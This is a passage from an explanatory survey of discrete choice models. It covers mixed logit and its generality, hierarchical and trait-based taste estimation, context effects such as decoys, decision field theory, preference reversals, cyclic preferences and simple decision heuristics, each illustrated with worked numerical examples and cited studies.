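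The analyst has to choose the shape of $f$. A normal distribution is convenient, but it always gives some people a weight with the wrong sign. If the weight on cost has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model implies that 16% of people would rather pay more. Distributions that stay on one side of zero avoid this, and Hess and van Cranenburgh used one for travel time and cost. They also tried a flexible distribution that can take almost any shape. It fitted the travel data better but needed 48 more parameters, and the simpler version scored better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. *MixDPO* (2026) applies mixed logit to the human comparisons that developers use to train language models.

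### How general mixed logit is

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under fairly mild conditions. Pick a tolerance, say 0.001. Some mixed logit then has choice probabilities that are all within 0.001 of the true ones, for every type of person and every set of options. The conditions are:

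- Features and traits stay within bounded ranges, and there is a maximum number of options.
- The options in a set differ in their recorded features.
- Utility is bounded and changes continuously, so similar people have similar preferences over similar options.
- Exact ties have probability zero.
- People's tastes are settled before they learn which options are on offer.

The proof uses the fact that a polynomial, a sum of powers and products of the features and traits, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. McFadden and Train replace the true utility with such a polynomial, let its coefficients vary randomly between people, and make its values very large compared with the Gumbel noise. Each simulated person then almost always picks the option that the true utility favours, so averaging over people gives back the true probabilities.

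So the theorem requires enough polynomial terms, but it doesn't specify how many are enough or which distribution to use. McFadden and Train also warn that the data may not identify the parameters. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) points out that most applied models, in which utility is a weighted sum of the raw features, are only a subclass of mixed logit.

That subclass can be quite restrictive. For example, if three patients would gain 10, 15 and 20 years, and years gained is the only recorded feature, the middle patient comes second whatever weight a person gives to years. The analyst can add a constant for the middle patient, shared by everybody. This will let some people rank that patient first or let some rank that patient last, but not both, so the model can't represent a population that contains both groups.

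*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) shows that mixed logit models can approximate every random utility model over a fixed list of options only if, roughly, the number of features is at least the number of options minus one. In sales data on four DVDs with two recorded features, linear mixed logit could not closely approximate half of the possible rankings. A retailer relying on it could remove the wrong DVD from the shelf. Adding the squares and the product of the two features would bring the total to five, which is usually enough for four options.

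None of this helps with violations of regularity. For a person with given weights, adding an option adds a positive term to the denominator of the logit formula, so the probability of choosing each old option falls, and so does its average over people. The theorem guarantees an approximation only to random utility models, and a population that chooses the nice pen more often once a plain pen is available doesn't fit such a model, because it violates the last condition on the list.

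McFadden and Train mention a looser formula, nicknamed "mother logit", in which an option's score can depend on the features of all the options in the set. It can approximate such choices, but it may not be a random utility model.

### From the group to the individual

So far the estimates describe a population. To learn one person's weights from a few answers, a hierarchical model treats that person as a draw from the population and estimates both levels together. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assumed that the weights $w_i$ of person $i$ come from a normal distribution around the group's average weights $w^g$:

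$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^g$ holds the spread of each weight and the correlations between them. For a single weight, the resulting estimate is approximately a compromise:

$$\hat{w}_i \approx \lambda\, w_i^{\text{own}} + (1-\lambda)\, w^g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

Here $w_i^{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the person's own answers, $s_i$ is its standard error, and $\tau$ is the spread of the weight in the group. Suppose the group average is 1, the spread is 1, and someone's first few answers give an own estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. Then $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 1.4. Sixteen times as many answers would cut the standard error to 0.5, and if the own estimate were still 3, the combined estimate would rise to 2.6.

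Kim and colleagues tested this on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when each choice kills different people. Their model had 18 weights, for features such as being old or being a doctor. They fitted it to eight answers per person and predicted the other five. Eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model also has to use other people's answers. The hierarchical model became more accurate as the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128. A rival that estimated each person separately did not, since it couldn't use one person's answers to learn about anybody else. Correlations between the weights also help. Someone who gives great weight to saving infants probably does the same for pregnant women, so the model can adjust both weights after seeing evidence about one.

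How well pulling estimates towards the group works depends on the distribution the model assumes for the group. In the population with gaps of +2 and −2, a normal distribution is centred at zero, so the model will estimate a gap near zero for a newcomer who has given only one or two answers, even though nobody in the population has such a gap. Assuming two latent classes would be better for this population.

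The most individualized approach is to fit a separate model to each person, as Cousins and colleagues did for kidney decisions. This assumes nothing about how people resemble each other, but it needs many answers from each person. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, point out that these estimates are unreliable when each person makes few choices, and recruiting more people doesn't fix this because each new person adds parameters. The table counts the parameters for a choice with five features.

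| Method | Parameters | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 5 | One per person |
| One trait that shifts every weight | 10 | One per person |
| Three latent classes | 17 | Several per person |
| Mixed logit, independent normal weights | 10 | Several per person |
| Mixed logit, correlated normal weights | 20 | Several per person, more people |
| Hierarchical model | 20 for the group, 5 per person | A handful per person |
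| Separate models for 100 people | 500 | Dozens per person |

An analyst can in principle estimate latent classes or a mixed logit from one choice per person, but must then infer the differences between people from the exact shape of the choice probabilities alone, which takes a very large sample. For survey work, *AllotNet* cites practitioners' guidance of about 200 respondents per subgroup and at least 500 appearances of each feature level. It describes hierarchical estimation as the established option for small samples.

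### A stranger's choice and a known person's next choice

All this machinery does surprisingly little for someone whose earlier choices nobody has seen. In the two-group example, the latent class model knows that half of the people pick the first patient with probability 0.88 and half with probability 0.12. For a stranger it has to average the two, which gives 0.5, exactly the pooled forecast. Its advantage appears once the person has answered:

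| Earlier answers seen | Average log loss on the next answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| The person's group is known | 0.37 |

Hess and van Cranenburgh show that the usual way of fitting these models favours those that predict a person's choices well from their earlier ones. The likelihood of a person's record is the product of a series of forecasts, each of which uses all the person's earlier answers. A model can therefore fit repeated choices far better than a plain logit just by capturing how alike one person's choices are, which doesn't help predict the choices of someone whose earlier choices are unknown.

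The effect was measured on 11,022 trips by 373 people, recorded with a phone app. For each trip, the traveller chose among up to six ways of travelling. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the option the traveller chose.

| Forecast | Plain logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| New person, no trips seen | 0.778 | 0.739 |
| New person, fourth trip after seeing three | 0.762 | 0.815 |
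| Known person, earlier trips ignored | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| Known person, earlier trips used | 0.774 | 0.857 |

Observing just one trip raised the mixed logit's figure for a new person by 0.06, and the gains levelled off after about twenty trips. In a second dataset, on hypothetical Covid-19 vaccines, using five earlier answers raised the probability assigned to the sixth from 0.33 to 0.46.

Averaging explains why mixed logit helps little in predicting strangers' choices, but not why it did worse than the plain logit on the trips. Hess and van Cranenburgh attribute this to the model's wrong assumption that stable tastes, distributed in the way the analyst chose, account for all the resemblance between one person's choices. The travellers repeated their choices more than that assumption allows. This may be because people who take the bus out usually take it back, or because their schedules limit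 their options, but errors in the estimated times and costs or a badly chosen distribution could also be responsible. The model can reproduce the extra repetition only by changing how much people differ, and here it overestimated the differences. When the researchers refitted the same model to predict trips one at a time, the standard deviation of people's liking for the bus dropped from 2.68 to 0.02. This version gave strangers' choices a probability of 0.781, slightly better than the plain logit.

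A simulation supports the explanation. When the data were generated from a mixed logit, so that the model was correct by construction, the usual fitting method lost only about a seventh as much accuracy on single choices as it did on the real data. The number of trips per person in the fitting data also mattered. With two trips, mixed logit predicted the choices of people outside the fitting data slightly better than the plain logit did, but with five or more it predicted them worse. Reading the estimated spread as a measure of how much people's tastes differ could be badly misleading, at least for choices as repetitive as these.

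The mixtures clearly helped in one task without using anyone's history. The last vaccine question had unusually long waits and high fees, and 72% of people chose a free vaccine. The model without random differences predicted 83%, while the mixed version predicted 72%. Hess and van Cranenburgh don't treat this result from a single question as general.

### Learning tastes from traits

If none of a person's choices have been observed, their weights can be predicted only from their traits, and the linear formula for $\beta_{ik}$ may miss some of the information in those traits. For example, income might matter only for people in full-time work, and an analyst who doesn't think of that combination will leave it out. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (Han, Zegras and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, to find such patterns. The model, called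 TasteNet, takes a person's traits as input and outputs that person's weights, which then go into an ordinary logit formula. The analyst can constrain the sign of a weight, for example so that a longer travel time never makes a trip more attractive, and can still calculate how much each person would pay to save an hour.

Han and colleagues first tested TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices in which the value of time depended on income, full-time work and flexible hours, and on combinations of these. On unseen choices, TasteNet was 78.6% accurate, as good as a logit model with the correct formula. Logit models that left out some of the combinations were about 72% accurate. Making the weight on time random in those models improved their log loss a little but not their accuracy.

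The random versions also estimated a statistically significant spread in tastes, even though traits completely determined each person's tastes in the simulated data. Differences that the analyst failed to link to traits appeared as unexplained variation. The same could happen with real data, so a large estimated spread doesn't prove that people's tastes can't be predicted from their traits.

Salvadé and Hillel extended the approach in 2025 and called the result functional effects models. Traits can determine the weights, or the constants that express a general liking for each option, or both. The function that links traits to these values can be a neural network, as in TasteNet, or boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

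They tested these models on two sets of travel choices. In Swissmetro, a Swiss survey, 1,192 people made 10,692 choices between car, train and a hypothetical underground maglev. The London data cover 81,086 real trips by 31,954 people. The table shows log loss on held-out choices.

| Model | Traits used | Swissmetro | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | No | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | No | 0.622 | 0.805 |
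| Neural network for constants and weights (TasteNet) | Yes | 0.670 | 0.691 |
| Boosted trees for constants and weights | Yes | 0.614 | 0.699 |
| Boosted trees for constants, with curved utilities | Yes | 0.630 | 0.673 |

None of the baselines had access to the traits, so the large gap to the plain logit shows that traits matter, at least in London. It is little evidence of whether a flexible function uses them better than a logit with a few well-chosen $\gamma$ terms. The London traits include having a driving licence and the number of cars in the household, but the model treats driving as available to everyone. Some of what it learns as a taste for driving must therefore be access to a car.

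The Swissmetro figures need more caution. Unrestricted trees that used no traits came close to the best result. Salvadé and Hillel kept households together when dividing the London data for fitting and tuning, but for Swissmetro they give only the percentages of the split. If one person's nine or so answers ended up on both sides, eight traits could partly identify that person, and the test would no longer measure how well the models predict the choices of new people.

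A simulated test shows more clearly what the method adds over random tastes. Salvadé and Hillel generated 100,000 choices in which each person's constants were an exact function of four traits. For new people, the two functional effects models recovered the constants with an average error of about 0.04, against 0.11 for a mixed logit. The log losses were almost the same, 1.34 and 1.35, because individual choices were mostly noise. The test also favoured the functional effects models, because the traits explained all the differences in people's constants and the mixed logit's forecasts used the average constants when they should have averaged the probabilities.

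Real traits explain much less, and these models always give two people with the same traits the same forecast, even if their past choices differ. An analyst can combine traits with past choices. In a follow-up, *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) used boosted trees inside nine kinds of choice model, including latent class and mixed logit. The boosted versions had a lower log loss than the usual linear ones in 35 of 36 comparisons on two travel datasets. Much of that gain may come from letting utility vary nonlinearly with features such as travel time, which improves the forecast even if everyone has the same tastes.

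## Modelling context effects and cyclic preferences

A model usually scores each option on its own, however flexibly it links traits to tastes. The nested, mixed and boosted models discussed so far all compute a patient's utility independently of the other patients on the list. But some choices depend on who those other patients are.

Take two patients who need a kidney. A would gain 20 years of life and has waited 6 years, while B would gain 10 and has waited 11. Suppose people split evenly between them. Adding a third patient can shift the balance in three ways:

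| Third patient | Years gained | Years waiting | Relation to A | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 18 | 5 | Slightly worse on both features | Attraction effect: A gains on B |
| C | 30 | 1 | More extreme, so A is now in the middle | Compromise effect: A gains on B |
| S | 22 | 5 | Very similar and about as good | Similarity effect: A loses ground to B |

D is a decoy. Hardly anyone should pick D, who is worse than A in every respect but better than B on years gained. Experimenters call A the target and B the competitor.

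The similarity effect is the red bus problem again, and correlated noise or a mixture of tastes can produce it. The other two effects can break regularity. Suppose A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when D joins the list. A random utility model draws the utilities from a distribution that doesn't depend on the list, so

$$P(A \mid \{A,B,D\}) = P(U_A > U_B \text{ and } U_A > U_D)$$
$$\le P(U_A > U_B) = P(A \mid \{A,B\})$$

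The left side would have to be 0.60 and the right side 0.50, which is impossible whatever the noise, the weights or the mixture of people. Real data sometimes look like this. Jena, Lodi and Sole (2021), in *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors*, describe an experiment in which people split evenly between cameras at \$170 and \$240. Adding a \$470 camera raised the share of the \$240 camera to 57%.

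But many published context effects don't break regularity. Suppose that with D on the list the shares are 0.48 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.12 for D. A now gets 55% of the votes that go to A or B, but its share of all votes has fallen. A random utility model can fit this if 10% of people rank D first and B second, and another 2% rank D first and A second. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably shift relative shares, such as A's 55% here. The attraction and compromise effects raised an option's absolute share only weakly. The evidence against random utility models is therefore weaker than one would expect from the number of published decoy effects.

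### A logit with pulls between options

The simplest repair is to let each option on the list raise or lower the utility of the others. If $a_{ij}$ is the pull that option $j$ exerts on option $i$, then

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp\left(v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(v_k + \sum_{j \ne k} a_{kj}\right)}$$

where every sum runs over the options in $S$. Give A and B a utility of 0 and D a utility of −3, and let D exert a pull of 0.5 on A, with no other pulls. Without D, A's share is a half. With D, the three exponentials are 1.65 for A, 1 for B and 0.05 for D, so A's share is 1.65/2.70, or 0.61. A positive pull from C on A would produce the compromise effect, and a negative pull from S on A would strengthen the similarity effect.

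This model can also reproduce any set of pairwise shares, including cycles, because the pulls act as a free adjustment for each pair. For example, the two-thirds majorities in the three-group public from the beginning form a cycle. If all utilities are zero and the winner of each pair gets a pull of $\ln 2$ from the loser, the model forecasts two thirds for every winner, and a third for each patient when all three are on the list. Both forecasts are right, but nobody's judgment in that public depends on which patients are listed, so finding a pull in pooled data is not evidence that anyone's judgment depends on context.

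This flexibility requires estimating many pulls. Four patients have 12 possible pulls between them, and 100 patients have 9,900. Jena and colleagues report that when Maragheh and colleagues (2018) fitted a model of this kind to small amounts of real data, it did no better than a plain logit. Such a model also can't predict the pull between two options that never appeared together, unless the analyst computes pulls from the options' features, for example with a neural network.

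Jena and colleagues instead start from a mixture of customer types with fixed rankings and add types that break regularity only when they are needed to explain the data. On sales from a chain of grocery and drug stores, allowing such types improved predictive accuracy by 12.5% on average. Some of this improvement may come from sensible choices rather than psychological bias. For example, tomato sauce probably sells better in a shop that stocks pasta, which breaks regularity.

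### Accumulator models

A pull of 0.5 describes the attraction effect without explaining why D helps A and not B. Accumulator models derive the pull from the options' features, by describing how preferences build up while a person thinks. The best known is decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed in the early 1990s. Hancock, Hess and Choudhury (2018), in *Decision field theory*, set out its steps:

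1. The person attends to one feature at a time, chosen at random. Features that matter more to them come up more often.
2. They compare each option with the average of the other options on that feature, with some random error.
3. They add the result to a running preference for each option. Earlier preferences fade, and similar options push against each other.
4. They stop when one preference reaches a threshold or when time runs out, and choose the option with the highest preference.

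Let $P_t$ be the list of preferences at moment $t$ and $V_t$ the comparisons made at that moment. The update is

$$P_t = F P_{t-1} + V_t, \qquad F_{ii} = 1 - \phi_2, \qquad F_{ij} = -\phi_2\, e^{-\phi_1 d_{ij}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two options, $\phi_2$ controls how fast preferences fade, and $\phi_1$ controls how quickly competition weakens with distance.

To see how this helps A, measure years gained in tens and years waiting in fives. A is then (2.0, 1.2), B is (1.0, 2.2) and D is (1.8, 1.0). Ignoring the random error, the comparisons are:

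| Attention on | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Years waiting | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

With equal attention to both features, A and B are tied. Now suppose $\phi_1 = 2$, $\phi_2 = 0.1$, and the comparison at each moment equals its average. At the second moment, A carries over 0.09 from its earlier preference and gains another 0.1. It also receives −0.085 times D's earlier preference of −0.2, which adds 0.017. B is too far from D to get this increase. A is now at 0.207 and B at 0.190, and the gap keeps growing.

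The similarity effect comes from attention switching. S and A both look good while the person thinks about years gained, so they split the choices made then, and B alone benefits when attention turns to waiting time. In the compromise effect, A lies close to both B and C, so a moment that is bad for A raises them both, and they then compete with each other.

At a fixed stopping time, the preferences roughly follow a multivariate normal distribution, so the last step is a probit calculation. Unlike in an ordinary probit model, the means and correlations depend on which options are available, so the model can violate regularity.

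The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, which Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote published in 2014, drops the switching of attention. Each option has an accumulator that starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, and the first to reach a threshold wins. What matters is how fast each one rises. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, explain that the rate depends on comparisons with every other option, and that comparisons between similar values get more weight. In a simplified form, option $i$ has the average rate

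$$r_i = r_0 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_k e^{-\lambda |x_{ik} - x_{jk}|}\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})$$

where $x_{ik}$ is its value on feature $k$. Take $\lambda = 1$. A beats D by 0.2 on both features, and after weighting this adds 0.33 to A's rate. A's comparisons with B cancel out. B trails D by 0.8 on years gained and leads by 1.2 on waiting time, but the larger difference gets less weight, and the two almost exactly cancel. So A's rate is 0.33 above the baseline $r_0$, B's is at the baseline, and D's is 0.33 below it. Without the weights, A and B would both be 0.4 above it. The actual rates vary randomly around these averages, so B still wins some of the time. The full model also curves the feature values and weights advantages and disadvantages differently, which helps it produce the other two effects.

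Both accumulator models predict that D helps A. In the simulations in *Where are the context effects?*, the two models disagree strongly about third options placed elsewhere, but nearly all experiments have used one particular placement. People also differ in which context effects they show. Hasan and colleagues cite two studies in which the attraction and compromise effects tended to occur together, while the similarity effect was negatively related to both. A model with one set of parameters for everybody averages over these differences.

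### How well decision field theory predicts

Hancock and colleagues tested decision field theory on two surveys about hypothetical journeys. In the Swiss survey, 389 rail users each chose nine times between two routes. In the British one, 368 commuters each chose ten times between their usual trip and two alternatives. The researchers fitted each model to 80% of the choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The table shows their totals converted to log loss per held-out choice. The random regret model assumes that people try to avoid choosing an option that is outdone by the ones they reject. With two options, it reduces to the logit.

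| Model | Swiss survey | British survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Plain logit | 0.46 | 1.01 |
| Random regret | Same as logit | 1.01 |
| Decision field theory | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Decision field theory predicted choices best in every test set, but this is weak evidence for its account of context effects. The Swiss rail users only ever saw two routes, so no third option could have influenced them. Adding the square roots of time and cost to the logit closed about 70% of its gap with decision field theory in the fitting data, which suggests that much of the theory's advantage came from a more flexible response to the features. In the British survey, a version of the theory that assumes endless deliberation achieved only a little over a third of the full version's improvement over the logit in the fitting data. The rest seems to have come from estimating how long people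 deliberate. Hancock and colleagues say that the memory and competition parameters had little effect on preferences.

Allowing for differences between people improved the fit more than switching models did. Replacing the logit with decision field theory improved the British log-likelihood from −3,722 to −3,599. Letting the theory's parameters vary between people improved it further, to −3,140. Hancock and colleagues didn't fit a mixed logit, but a mixed random regret model that Hess and two colleagues had fitted to the same data reached −3,175. So most of decision field theory's advantage disappears when the model it is compared with also allows tastes to vary, at least on the data used to fit the models.

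Decision field theory is also awkward to use. It took up to 200 times as long to fit as a logit, and its predictions depend on the units. Multiplying every travel time by ten made it fit the Swiss choices noticeably worse, while a logit fits just as well because its weight on time is divided by ten. The extra work is easier to justify when context effects are likely. In an earlier comparison that Hancock and colleagues describe, the theory matched logit and probit on ordinary consumer choices but beat them on sets designed to produce context effects.

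### Decoys outside stylised tasks

Researchers disagree about how often real choices are like that. The attraction effect is easy to find when options are short lists of numbers. In a registered report, whose design the journal accepted before the data were collected, Hasan and colleagues showed 2,293 people products such as apartments, laptops and paper towels, described by two features each. People who saw a decoy chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor, a relative share of 0.6. The effect was statistically significant in 23 of 24 arrangements of the display.

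The effect was strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third, and weaker when the competitor stood between the other two. It was also larger when the display used numbers rather than bar charts. Two products from an earlier study that had found large effects gave significant results in 20 of the 24 arrangements, but three new products did so in only 11, even though they had more answers.

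Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that such tasks don't resemble shopping, since someone buying a television looks at the picture and doesn't read that one brand's quality is 7.3 and another's is 8.8. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylised options, and they couldn't replicate any of them. In the same year, Yang and Lynn tried 91 scenarios and found a significant effect in 24% of those that used numbers, but only 4% of those that used pictures or verbal descriptions. Results with simple shapes are inconsistent too. Rath and colleagues mention experiments in which the decoy reduced choices of the target.

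Itamar Simonson replied that a decoy may not work if people can't see that the target is better, for example because the freshness of fruit or the quality of a television picture is hard to judge (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2014). Other critics objected to decoys that were repellent, such as a mouldy apple. These replies explain many of the failures, but they also narrow the claim, so a forecaster has to know how often real buyers notice that one option is better than another.

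*Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, a study of an online diamond retailer, estimates that when one diamond beat another on price and quality, buyers detected this only 11% to 25% of the time. Sales of the better diamond rose when they did, and UBC Sauder reports that the decoy effect increased the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%. These estimates come from a model of sales records, not from an experiment, so the model has to separate the decoy effect from the appeal the better diamond already has as a good buy.

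Few experiments on context effects involve real purchases. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in marketing journals. Of the 169 tests of the attraction effect, only ten made at least some participants pay for what they chose, and four took place in real shops or on real websites. There is also no simple correction for hypothetical choices. In the studies Lang cites, real payment strengthened the attraction effect, but weakened the compromise effect in two studies and made no clear difference to it in a third.

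Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, ran an experiment on a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They randomly chose 7,584 artists with two subscription plans and emailed them a suggestion to add a decoy, a more expensive plan with no extra rewards. Another 994 artists got no email. Only 4.4% of the first group added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the others, so the experiment gives little information about the size of the effect. The estimated effect on sales was clearly significant only for artists in the middle half by previous sales, and it implies that a decoy would multiply their sales by about 300, which is not credible. The extra sales also came from more subscribers, whereas a decoy should mainly move subscribers from the cheaper plan to the more expensive one. A separate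 analysis of the two original plans did find a higher average price in that group, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Kato and colleagues also review experiments in which quick, intuitive choices showed a stronger attraction effect than careful ones. That is a problem for decision field theory, at least in its basic form, because the gap between A and B in the earlier example grows with deliberation.

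### The form of the question

People's preferences between the same options can also change with the question they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a gamble with a likely small prize and one with an unlikely large prize, and then to put a price on each. Many chose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money in 1979, expecting to discredit the finding, and got the same result.

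A single utility scale can't produce this preference reversal except through noise. A gamble's price is the sum of money with the same utility, so the gamble with the higher utility must also have the higher price. One way to model the reversal is to weight chance and prize differently for choosing and pricing. Take the earlier gambles, a 19% chance of \$23.50 and a 94% chance of \$4.75. The safer gamble's chance of winning is 4.95 times as large, and the riskier gamble's prize is larger by the same factor. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of chance and prize. If people give chance a weight of 1.5 and prize a weight of 1 when choosing, the safer gamble's utility is 0.8 higher and 69% choose it. If the weights swap when people set prices, 69% price the riskier gamble higher.

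This fits the reversal without explaining it, whereas Shubatt and Yang's account of hard comparisons can explain it without any change in weights.

Framing changes how the options are described. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were saving 200 people for certain or a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% took the gamble.

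Prospect theory can reproduce this if the description moves the reference point. With the exponent of 0.88 from earlier, saving 200 people has a value of 106, and the gamble has a value of 93. When the outcomes are counted as deaths, the certain option has a loss of 195 and the gamble has a loss of 186, before both are multiplied by 2.25, so the gamble is now less bad. To use this in a forecast, the analyst must know which reference point people adopt, because the same patient can be described as someone who "would gain 20 years" or who "would lose 20 years without a transplant".

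Order effects are the easiest to add to a model. A constant of 0.2 for the first option listed turns an even split into 55% for that option. If experimenters randomise the order, the advantage cancels out in the population shares, but it makes individual answers harder to predict unless the model includes the order each person saw. A single constant may not be enough, since the order changed how much the decoy helped the target in Hasan and colleagues' experiment.

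### Cycles within one person

For decades, the standard evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences was an experiment Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from \$5 to \$4. Simple decision rules can produce a cycle among these gambles. A person might choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because their chances of winning are almost the same, but prefer the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, whose chances differ noticeably.

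Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to stop them remembering their answers. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and by this standard some participants' preferences were cyclic.

Condorcet's paradox can arise in one person's choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a professor who always meets a student at the place nearest to that day's classroom, so her ranking of three meeting places is different on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over a term the choices she makes most often between each pair of places form a cycle.

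They therefore asked whether a mixture of transitive rankings could explain Tversky's data, using the triangle inequality from earlier, $P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1$. When people must choose one option from each pair of at most five options, a suitable mixture exists exactly when all these inequalities hold, and five gambles give 20 of them.

Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality. But with 20 answers per pair, chance could easily produce violations, and only one participant's violation was statistically significant (p = 0.01), while another's was borderline (p = 0.05). Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the inequalities significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student. *Risky decision making*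 lists other attempts that also failed to replicate Tversky's pattern.

The test would have caught most large violations. It rejected the mixture in 77% of simulations in which the true probabilities broke the inequalities. But Regenwetter and colleagues drew those probabilities evenly from all possible violations, so the figure is a weaker guide to how well the test detects mild cycles.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive either. For example, a person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time, and have all three preferences reversed the rest of the time. Their preferences always form a cycle, but they pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, like the three-group public, and so satisfy every triangle inequality.

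Researchers can tell these cases apart only by looking at the answers a person gives in one session, before their preferences have had time to change. Within a session, the cyclic person would always produce a cycle, while members of the three-group public never would. More recent analyses of whole patterns of answers, and of how quickly people give them, have found some cycles that changing preferences and random errors don't easily explain. Cyclic preferences probably exist, but Tversky's experiment is poor evidence for them.

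## Decision trees and simple rules

Tversky chose his gambles to detect people using a simple rule: take the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ noticeably. People who follow such a rule don't add up an option's good and bad points, so a weighted sum misdescribes how they choose. A natural way to write the rule down is as a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a choice or a prediction.

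Researchers use decision trees in three ways. Some psychologists use a tree to describe how a person thinks, meaning that the person really asks the tree's questions in that order. Statisticians fit trees to data to predict well, whether or not anyone asks the tree's questions. In some models of shopping, the questions are only about which products are on the shelf. These uses are easy to confuse, and a tree that predicts well is not by itself evidence about how anyone thinks.

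### Rules that skip the weighing

Tallying is perhaps the simplest rule. A person counts the features that favour each option and picks the option with more, ignoring the size of the differences. In the kidney example from the start, patient A would gain more years, has more dependents and has a normal weight, while patient B has waited longer and could work more. A wins three to two and would still win if B had waited 30 years instead of seven.

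Tallying can produce a cycle. One person who tallies the features of the three hypothetical patients introduced at the beginning gets the same cycle as the three-group public, because each feature counts as a vote.

A person using a lexicographic rule ranks the features by importance, chooses the option that is better on the most important one, and looks at the next only to break a tie. This works like alphabetical order and can't produce a cycle. A lexicographic semiorder adds a tolerance, so the person uses the first feature only if the options differ on it by enough. For example, a person might compare two patients by years gained if the difference is at least 2 years, and by number of dependents otherwise.

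| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 2 |
| Z | 8 | 3 |

X and Y differ by only one year, so the person compares dependents and picks Y. Y and Z also differ by one year, so the person compares dependents again and picks Z. But X and Z differ by two years, which is enough for the person to decide on the first feature alone and pick X. The person therefore prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

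This cycle involves no noise and no change of mind. If the person also slips on one answer in ten, the triangle inequality from earlier gives

$$P(Z,Y) + P(Y,X) - P(Z,X) = 0.9 + 0.9 - 0.1 = 1.7$$

which is far above the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can imitate this person. The rule also gives no clear answer when all three patients are on the list. Someone who compares two patients and then pits the winner against the third will always end up choosing the one they left until last.

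The priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006, applies the same idea to gambles. For gambles without losses, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, choose the gamble with the better smallest prize.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
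3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

The smallest prize in each of Tversky's gambles is nothing. The chances of getting nothing differ by about 4 percentage points between neighbouring gambles, so the heuristic picks the gamble with the larger prize. They differ by about 17 points between the first and last gambles, so there it picks the gamble with the better chance of winning. Together these choices form the cycle that Tversky was looking for. The heuristic has no parameters to fit, which makes it easy to test, but it predicts that everybody makes the same choice.

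Elimination by aspects, which Tversky published in 1972, does allow for variation. An aspect is something an option either has or lacks. The person picks an aspect at random, with more important ones more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, give the probability of each order of aspects. With three aspects of weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the chance of considering them in that order is

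$$\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3} \times \frac{w_2}{w_2+w_3}$$

For weights of 5, 3 and 2 this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

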